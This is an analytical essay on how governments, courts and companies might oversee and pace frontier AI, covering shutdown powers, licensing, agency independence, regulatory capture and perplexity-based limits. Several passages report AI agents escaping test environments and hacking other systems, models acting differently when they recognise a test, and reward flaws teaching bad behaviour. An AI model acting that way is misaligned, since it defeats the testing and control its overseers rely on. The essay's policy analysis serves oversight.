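California's government wants a power designed specifically to stop AI models. On 18 November Governor Newsom published recommendations that he had commissioned in September. The state, instead of each developer, would set baseline safety standards, and independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This division of labour resembles the regulatory markets proposed by Gillian Hadfield, one of the four expert advisers on the recommendations.

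Companies would also have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their own models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The procedures may be as important as the power to order a shutdown, because a company can't obey the order until it knows which data centres run the model, which business customers have their own access to it, and what happens to an AI agent halfway through a bank transfer. A regulator could ask companies to practise a shutdown, much as fire inspectors ask for fire drills.

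Even a well-organised shutdown hurts people who depend on the model. The June executive order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. If an agency suddenly shut down one of those models, its users would lose part of their defences, while attackers could switch to another model. The agency would often do less damage by disabling only the dangerous function, or by exempting known defenders for a few weeks.

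The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. This is the most ambitious recommendation and the hardest to put into practice. Khan argues that a duty to monitor such progress can't bind anyone until there is an agreed way to measure it, and a cap has the same problem. Regulators might limit the computing time that AI systems spend on experiments no person has approved, but a developer could comply by having one employee approve hundreds of experiments an hour, too many to review properly.

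It isn't clear how strict the cap would be. The governor's office describes an authority to impose a cap, while Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report for including a ban. Since AI already writes most of the code at the largest developers, a broad ban could cover much of their daily work.

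The legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. AVERI, the auditing institute, wants Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers before then.

Congress could also make the effort pointless by overriding state laws. OpenAI's blueprint calls for a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks, and the company argues that no state can fully match the expertise, resources and access that federal testing requires. Khan worries that Congress could do this before CAISI's methods are ready, which would remove the old rules before the new ones work. Anthropic opposes any override unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its own proposals.

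### The commission that never reached the ballot

Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), an earlier and more detailed proposal for a ballot initiative, would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the commission could have certified companies each year, issued emergency orders, fined companies up to 20 per cent of their Californian revenue and, in limited circumstances, delayed increases in their systems' capabilities. Some wilful violations would have carried two to six years in prison.

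The initiative's trigger was a "capability expansion", which could happen without a new model. Until the commission wrote its own criteria, a company would have triggered review by doing any of several things, including:

- training or running a system with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with 50 per cent more than its previous best system, whichever was lower
- gaining more than five million new Californian users within six months
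- letting a system work for more than 24 hours without a human check
- enabling a system to modify or copy itself
- removing or materially weakening a safeguard

This approach has an advantage over rules tied to release, because an old model can become more dangerous when its developer connects it to bank accounts or removes a filter. It also comes closer than most designs to requiring a licence before training, since a large enough training run would have counted as an expansion.

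Detailed triggers can go out of date quickly, however. Another trigger applied when a system improved by 20 per cent or more on certain tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If a developer's last model had scored 90 per cent, its next would have needed an impossible 108 per cent to set off the trigger. The commission would have reviewed the criteria at least once a year and would have fixed this fault, but developers would probably have noticed it first.

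The commission could also grade expansions by risk, exempting trivial ones and requiring approval for the riskiest. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed hazard levels for AI. Grading makes sense because a slightly better chatbot doesn't need the same scrutiny as a system that can design viruses. But it would also create a new source of disputes between developers and the regulator, since a model's grade would determine how long it had to wait.

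For emergency orders, the burden of proof would have been on the commission. Under the interim rules, it would have needed substantial evidence that an AI system had directly caused, or was about to cause, one of a few listed harms, including ten deaths, 100 people in hospital, and the loss of essential services to more than 100,000 residents for over a day. The commission could therefore have acted on a smaller disaster than SB 53 counts as catastrophic, but only when the disaster was close or had already happened.

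The California Secretary of State (2026) cleared the proponent of an initiative to establish an AI safety commission to begin collecting signatures on 4 February. The initiative needed 546,651 signatures and was not on the 3 November ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. A related initiative would have required certain AI companies with nonprofit origins to get a new board's approval before materially expanding their technology. The California Secretary of State lists it as having failed on 14 August.

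### Recall in the European Union

European Union law already includes a power to recall models. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A company with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

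The AI Act lets developers release these models without prior approval. If an evaluation gives the Commission serious and substantiated grounds for concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. The burden of justifying intervention therefore falls mostly on the Commission, but it can demand documents and access to the model. An American official working from a redacted summary would have less evidence.

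The first cases may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research prevents the Commission from regulating such testing, according to an October article in The Next Web. If they are right, Europe's strongest power applies only once customers can buy a model, even if the model hacked other systems during earlier testing.

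### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

Supporters of giving agencies the power to block a model often compare AI with industries that need permission to sell their products. Before approving an airliner, for example, regulators expect a failure that would destroy it to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the results. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

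The calculation holds only if the systems fail independently, and AI safeguards often don't. Two filters that each miss 1 harmful request in 100 would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. But if a developer trained both on similar examples, a wording that gets past one filter will often get past the other, and the real figure could be close to 1 in 100. Attackers also look for weak spots, which makes these failures less random than those caused by metal fatigue.

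Medicines are a closer comparison, because nobody can calculate from a molecule's structure everything it will do in the body. Regulators rely on experiments instead. The company gives the drug to one group of patients and something else to another, and has to show that the benefits outweigh the harm. Even a good trial can miss rare effects. If a side effect strikes a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is

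(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore can't rule out harm to one patient in 1,000. Merck's painkiller Vioxx had been on sale for five years when the company withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The same arithmetic applies to a model. If it behaves well in 10,000 test runs, the true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be 3 in 10,000. At 100 million tasks a day, that would be 30,000 dangerous acts daily. The estimate also assumes that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test, which isn't a concern when testing a drug's effect on the liver.

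Nuclear power is the usual precedent for requiring a licence before training, since an American company needs permission to build a reactor as well as to run it. Engineers can predict a good deal about a reactor from its design, but officials can predict much less about what a finished model will do from its training plan. At that stage, they could check little beyond the developer's competence and security.

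A more useful nuclear precedent dates from 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The agency didn't have to prove that an accident was about to happen. Anthropic's proposal to act against developers with missing or inadequate evaluations follows the same reasoning. It avoids much of the measurement problem, because officials don't need to know how dangerous a model is to establish that an evaluator had only two days with it. The case for stopping a careless company is currently much stronger than the case for having an agency certify that a model is safe.

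### Models still inside the company

A rule about releases doesn't cover what a model does before release. The escapes from test environments happened during the companies' own testing, so requiring approval before release would not have prevented them. A developer might also use an unreleased model for months to speed up its research. The main designs handle the period before release very differently.

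| Design | How it reaches models used only inside the company | Could officials stop that use? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Risk reports cover internal models that are substantially riskier than public ones | Perhaps, if internal use counts as deployment |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Certified outside assessors periodically review highly capable internal deployments | No |
| US executive order | Developers may volunteer access before release | No |
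| California's recommendations | Independent testing starts during training | Yes, at least through the cap on self-improvement |
| California ballot initiative | A large training run counts as a capability expansion | Yes, by delaying the expansion |
| EU AI Act | Lawyers disagree about the research exemption | Unsettled |

Enforcement would also be harder for internal models. Anyone can check that a public model has gone offline, but confirming that a developer has stopped using an internal one requires inspecting the developer's records or computers, or hearing about it from an employee. An inspector who had followed the model since training, as California recommends, would at least know which records and computers to check.

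A regulator that delayed internal use of a model could also delay the discovery of the faults it was worried about, because developers find many faults by running a model internally and watching what it does. Limits on what an unreleased model may connect to, such as the open internet, would interfere less with this testing than a ban on running the model.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because customers used it as an online service. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run. An agency could order websites and cloud companies to stop offering such a model, but it would be unlikely to find the copies on private machines. Because a recall would come too late to prevent harm, the agency would have to review these models before publication.

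The Californian initiative exempted models whose weights were already public under an open licence, since no company controlled them any longer, but it treated the decision to publish as an expansion that needed an assessment first. The assessors would have had to consider altered versions of the model too, because people who download a model can retrain it and remove its safeguards. The commission would have had no authority over a foreign developer with no research staff in California, even though Californians could download its weights.

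Theft also creates copies that an agency can't recall. Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their model weights against outsiders and their own staff, and to test those defences regularly. An agency could go further and refuse to let a developer with poor security train a model that would be worth stealing. That may be the best argument for requiring a licence before training, because officials can inspect a company's security without predicting what its next model will be able to do.

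## Keeping the overseers in check

An agency that can take a model off the market could use that power to help one company, punish another for criticising the government, or please a president. The Fable 5 order took one developer's models offline in June, and outsiders could not tell whether officials would have treated a rival the same way. The review function of oversight is meant to settle such doubts, but every safeguard against bad orders also slows the agency when it has good reason to act.

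### Limits on how an agency can act

The simplest safeguard is to make the agency sue, so that a judge hears both sides before the developer loses anything. This stops orders that have no evidence behind them. The temporary orders that Anthropic suggests for emergencies would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. Similarly, in American courts, a restraining order that a judge grants without hearing the other side expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A company that had to halt a model earning $10 billion a year would lose about $380 million in 14 days, so the threat of even a temporary order might keep it from criticising officials.

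A second safeguard limits the agency to violations listed in the law, so that officials can't choose a target first and find a reason later. This causes almost no delay when the violation is a missing report, but a long one when a new kind of danger appears, because the agency has to wait for legislators to extend the list.

Anthropic would also make the agency hold equally capable models to the same standards and ignore anything unrelated to the models' evaluations or dangerous abilities. If officials blocked one model because users could bypass its safeguards, they would have to check whether its rivals had the same weakness, which takes time. The rule is also hard to enforce because a developer can't prove unequal treatment without seeing its competitors' confidential evaluations, though a judge could read them in private.

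Where the agency can act without a court's approval, an expedited appeal limits how long a mistaken order does harm. The appeal does little harm to the public if the order stays in force until the court rules. If the court suspends the order during the appeal, the model goes back into use before anyone has settled whether it is dangerous. Legislators should therefore decide whether orders stay in force during an appeal by default, as well as how fast the court must rule.

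### The dispute over California's commission

Legislators can also divide the power to appoint an agency's leaders. California debated this in July, when SB 813 still included a seven-member standards commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the governor would have appointed five members: one each from a large and a small AI business, an academic, and one representative each for civil society and workers. The Attorney General and the president of the state accountancy board would have held the other two seats.

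Encode, an advocacy group, wanted the legislature to appoint a meaningful share of the members so that no single branch had undue influence. The bill's author agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. The governor would have lost the majority if those two seats had come out of the governor's five, but would have kept it, with five of nine, if they had been extra seats.

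Divided appointments make it harder for one leader to fill an agency with loyalists, but they also cause vacancies and deadlock. The Federal Election Commission, on which neither party may hold more than three of the six seats, spent most of 2020 without enough members to make formal decisions. An AI commission without a quorum couldn't block or clear a model.

The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. It also noted that the bill did not say whether the commission's standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking process, with public comment and judicial review. The second objection was fair, since even a balanced commission can make arbitrary decisions if no procedure binds it.

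The legislature then dropped the commission. The signed text on GovBuddy gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, whose secretary the governor appoints, so the governor ended up with more control than in the version Encode had objected to. That control matters little yet, because the agency only designates evaluators. It would matter much more if legislators adopted Newsom's recommendation to let the state order an emergency shutdown.

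### Fixed terms after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Members of the Californian commission would have served four-year terms. A fixed term is supposed to let officials make unpopular decisions without losing their jobs, but it also keeps bad officials in place. This protection works only if the law restricts dismissal, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) largely ended such restrictions for federal agencies.

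In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. It held that officials who exercise executive power must be removable at will. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court, and an agency with blocking power over AI would do much the same. Even if Congress gave the head of that agency a seven-year term, the president could fire them at any time.

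The majority argued that voters can hold a president responsible only if the president controls the people who carry out the law, and that "independent" officials often become more dependent on Congress. It relied partly on Madison, who told the first Congress that officials should depend on the president, and the president on the community. According to FBT Gibbons's summary, the three dissenters replied that Congress had long been free to give some agencies a degree of political independence, and that the ruling greatly increases presidential power. For AI, the majority's reasoning is weakest where a president benefits from a decision that voters can't see, such as a quiet approval for a friendly company.

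The exceptions are narrow. On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). That decision rests on the central bank's unusual history, which a new AI agency would lack. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the Court left open the position of agencies in the legislative branch. Congress might therefore place a testing body there, alongside the Government Accountability Office, but probably only if it reported its findings and left others to issue orders. Jones Day (2026) points out that the ruling on independent agencies doesn't directly address civil servants, so the staff who run the tests still have some protection, though the government may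 now challenge it. That ruling interprets the federal constitution's article on the presidency, so it does not stop California from creating its own independent commission.

A 2024 ruling, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, has the opposite effect. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. Suppose a statute lets officials block models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophe, and the agency reads this as a chance above 1 in 10,000. A judge could choose a higher figure and put the model back on sale. That would hamper an honest agency as well as a president who had installed a loyal director to stretch the phrase. Congress can reduce the uncertainty by writing the figure into the law or by expressly leaving it to the agency.

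Together, the two rulings make protection for federal officials less useful and precise legal duties more useful, because a president can replace the official who applies a list of violations but needs Congress to change the list.

### Money, deadlines and outside lawsuits

In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) proposes several safeguards that don't depend on who runs the agency. One is a separate source of money, so that legislators can't withhold money from an agency that annoys their donors. Her model is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its budget from the Federal Reserve. But this arrangement hasn't fully protected the bureau's funding from its own leadership or from Congress. In February 2025 its acting director declined to ask for the next instalment, and later that year Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

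Industry fees are another source of funding. The failed Californian ballot initiative would have charged developers up to 0.5 per cent of their revenue in the state to fund a commission that the Legislative Analyst's Office expected to cost tens of millions of dollars a year (*A.G. File No. 2025-034*, 2026). An agency funded by fees doesn't have to wait for a yearly budget. But at the full rate, a commission that blocked a model worth $2 billion in Californian sales would lose $10 million of its own income. A fixed fee per developer would avoid this.

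An agency can also favour companies by doing nothing. Kornbluh would set firm deadlines for the agency's rules, with default rules that take effect if it misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. If the Environmental Protection Agency failed to set treatment standards in time, burying the untreated waste would become illegal, which gave the waste industry a reason to want the standards finished. This is the only safeguard here that makes an agency faster. But hurried officials may write poor rules, or a crude default may take effect because the subject was difficult. For AI, where even the measurements are unsettled, the default would need to be tolerable, such as an extra outside evaluation.

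Kornbluh also wants citizens and state attorneys general to be able to enforce federal rules, so that a captured agency can't ignore a violation. Under several environmental laws, citizens must give 60 days' notice before they sue, which gives the government time to act first. They must also show that the violation harms them, which is difficult when the harm is a small added risk of catastrophe for everybody. State attorneys general usually have an easier time in court, and they already enforce the federal law on children's online privacy. Many of them hope to become governor, so they have the kind of personal motive Madison wanted. But a developer could face lawsuits in several states over the same model, some brought mainly for publicity.

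### Capture by industry

Companies rarely need bribes to capture a regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to get the regulation they want, because a few companies have a great deal at stake in each decision while millions of people each have only a little. In AI, the first route to capture is officials' dependence on developers' expertise. Officials who can't run their own tests must ask developers what a result means, and over time they may come to see the risks as developers do. Kornbluh puts the budget of CAISI, which the administration has since renamed, at about $10 million a year. By comparison, the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs.

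High pay at AI companies also gives government testers who hope to work there a reason not to offend them. According to Kornbluh, Anthropic's stock-market listing left hundreds of its employees with more than $100 million each, or ten times CAISI's annual budget. Banning testers from industry jobs for a year or two after they leave would help, but it would also deter good applicants, and a shortage of testers would mean longer queues for testing.

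The evidence is mixed on whether regulators who later move to industry are more lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the commission had generally been tougher enforcers, apparently because toughness displayed their skill. This may not hold for AI, because a developer might prefer to hire a tester who had been easy to deal with, whereas a defence firm benefits from hiring a formidable prosecutor.

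### Who certified the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have depended on the industry's expertise for decades. The FAA lets selected Boeing employees check and approve designs on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first kept most of the 87 certification plans for its own engineers. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans then in place to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA itself issued the final certificate in March 2017.

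The fatal fault was in software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. MCAS pushed it down again by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The version Boeing first described to the FAA worked only in unusual high-speed conditions and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle.

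FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the engineers certifying the system and the staff who set pilot training requirements told the inspector general that they hadn't known. The training staff had let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived them. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator.

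In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading made MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, push a Lion Air flight's nose down repeatedly until it crashed, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had warned pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

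Several safeguards therefore failed at once. The delegated employees worked for Boeing, whose design they were judging, and 39 per cent of respondents to a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by House investigators had perceived undue pressure. The FAA's own departments didn't share what they knew. After the first crash, the agency had the evidence and the power to ground the aircraft but waited.

Congress changed the system by law in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems to it. The FAA can't delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also penalises company supervisors who interfere with delegated staff. These reforms dealt mainly with design. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737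 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, a manufacturing fault that better design review would not have caught.

A developer could change an AI system between evaluation and release, much as Boeing changed MCAS, for instance by giving a model access to more tools. An evaluation should expire when the developer makes a material change, and everyone in the agency who relied on it should be told why. Other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did, which is also a reason to keep more than one regulator. If the federal government were slow to act against a model, a state or the European Commission might act sooner.

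### Fewer people in the chain

The Boeing employees who felt pressure could at least report it, but Myerson worries about organisations in which few such people remain. He divides workers into "networkers", who process information and could do their jobs from home, and "caretakers", who look after things on site. Twentieth-century technology increased the number of networkers and created a large, educated middle class, which he thinks may have helped democracy to spread. He fears that AI will reverse this trend because it can do networkers' work. He proposes strengthening the local foundations of political institutions.

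An oversight agency could lose staff to AI in the same way. Suppose that each official who learns of an improper order has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 200 officials, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If AI agents replace all but 20 of the officials, that chance falls to 18 per cent.

Myerson calls all current predictions of AI's social impact informed speculation, and parts of his argument are open to doubt. The Soviet Union had an enormous class of educated administrators without becoming democratic. AI also cuts costs for small organisations, so a town council or a campaign group might gain proportionally more from it than a ministry. If organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there will be time to notice the loss of staff and respond. The narrower point about whistleblowers is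 less doubtful, because it requires only that an agency automate its own work.

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) also starts from the loss of people who can refuse an order, and proposes giving the other branches of government their own AI. Congress would have models as strong as the executive's and as much total computing power. Its automated inspectors would see every input, output and reasoning step of the executive's AI agents. If they found unconstitutional behaviour, Congress could quickly suspend payment for the executive's computers. Courts would also use AI to widen their supervision, but judges would still make the decisions.

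Automated inspectors are needed because no committee or judge could read a government department's records on the scale of Anthropic's search for incidents, which covered about 481 million transcripts. Human inspectors are also vulnerable to pressure from the executive. Congress put inspectors general in federal agencies in 1978, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them on one night in January 2025. An automated inspector would be harder to intimidate, though the executive could still cut off its access.

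Fisher acknowledges that it is hard to know whether to trust the AI that does the auditing. He would begin with systems that people still build and audit, use those to check their successors, and have several independently developed AIs check one another. He says this chain must start before AI development is automated, but automation is already well under way. Independently developed models may still share blind spots if they learned from similar data. An inspector with access to everything the executive's agents do would also hold many secrets, making it an especially valuable target for spies.

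The power to suspend payments also has a legal problem. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't reverse executive decisions by its own vote alone and has to pass a law, which the president may veto. Congress could avoid this by funding the computers for only a month at a time, but a missed vote might then shut down systems that hospitals or the armed forces rely on. Better tools also won't make legislators willing to investigate a president of their own party. Courts have to hear the cases that come before them, so they may have more use for AI assistance, but a judge reviewing an order against a developer would need a tool that neither the developer nor the government had built.

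## Limits agreed between companies and between countries

A national agency can restrain only the developers within its reach, and a developer that slows down voluntarily may just lose its lead. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI models because progress since the summer had been extremely fast. Anthropic could have slowed down alone, but a simple model shows why a company might refuse to.

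### Why a developer may not slow down alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows their yearly profits in billions of dollars, using invented figures, with A's profit first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B slows down, A earns 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If B races, A earns 3 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and earn 3, although each would have earned 6 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because it doesn't change these payoffs.

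Inspections and fines do change them. Suppose inspectors catch a racing developer with probability *p* and fine it *F* billion dollars. Racing gains a developer $2 billion in either column, so slowing down is the better choice when

p × F > 2

With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a $5 billion fine, racing against a slow rival earns $5.5 billion on average ($8 billion minus $2.5 billion in expected fines), which is less than the $6 billion earned by honesty. If the chance of detection is only 20 per cent, the fine has to exceed $10 billion. False accusations weaken the deterrent. If inspectors also wrongly fine honest developers 10 per cent of the time, a $5 billion fine reduces the average earnings from honesty to $5.5 billion, the same as racing with a 50 per cent chance of detection, so developers no longer have a reason to prefer honesty.

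Nobody can reliably fine a great power, but a country that discovers cheating can start racing again. Suppose the profits in the table build up evenly over a ten-month agreement. A cheating country earns at the rate of 8 until its rival notices and at the rate of 3 afterwards, so cheating is more profitable than complying only if it stays hidden for more than six months. Quick detection can therefore deter cheating as a fine would. It no longer does so if a few months' head start lets a country automate its AI research and stay ahead for good.

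Fear of accidents can also change developers' incentives. If each developer expects to lose another $3 billion whenever anyone races, racing against a slow rival earns only $5 billion, less than it would earn by slowing down too. A developer that trusts its rival to slow down will therefore do the same. But if the rival races, slowing down loses $2 billion and racing breaks even. These developers need reliable information about each other more than they need fines. AI companies whose leaders believe their own warnings may be closer to this case than to the prisoner's dilemma.

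### OpenAI's proposal

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

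Altman and Brockman argue that careful companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. They say OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". A developer will therefore sometimes slow down alone, at least temporarily and after an alarming incident. But Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and these details determine whether slowing down is the better choice.

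Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a more specific proposal eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested common limits that would hold until researchers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki also wants developers to agree on tests and check each other's safety claims.

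### Perplexity as a yardstick

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it then predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a weak model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the weak model and 0.69 for the better one.

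Stanciuc reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the models' uncertainty fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.2. Over the same period, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems, even though the drop looks small. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but he can't say which ones. He also expects today's main methods of auditing a model's alignment to get worse as models approach that level.

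Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a measure, because perplexity falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would fall below the compute thresholds in California and New York.

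Comparing companies is harder because Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models each give the correct word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring prediction per character on the same text would solve most of this problem. The choice of text also matters, and OpenAI tested its models on computer code, according to Raschka (2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

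### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on the measure of overall ability that Kaplan used. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI data that support Kaplan, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 having similar perplexity scores despite almost three years of progress between them. But pretraining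 has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit on loss would restrict developers more now than it would have then.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure by changing their training so that the loss gets worse but the model doesn't. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains it, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to find subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

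The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. A model trained this way learns to do whatever earns the reward, even if a flaw in a training exercise rewards bad behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of these training exercises, and Kaplan cites evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

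Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think developers would notice the worst gaming of the standard and could then amend it. Their argument is persuasive for a first agreement. But they also think reinforcement learning alone might turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, so a durable agreement would need other measures.

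Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He would combine these measures with Amodei's idea that developers wait for a period after training a new model before using it to build stronger AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It also announces a plan to embed outside evaluators who would check such figures.

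Those measures track the danger more closely than perplexity does, but they are harder for outsiders to check. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Rivals deciding whether to keep an agreement would have to trust METR's judgement.

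### Why competition law matters

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether it did any harm, and an agreement between AI companies not to build better models could look similar. A good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public.

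On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Public statements alone seem weak evidence of an agreement, since the law allows companies to make similar decisions independently and to ask the government to regulate them. But a signed limit would clearly be an agreement, and private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses.

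Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. Companies can compare ways of testing for biological weapons without restricting what anyone sells. They would take a much greater legal risk by agreeing to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.7.

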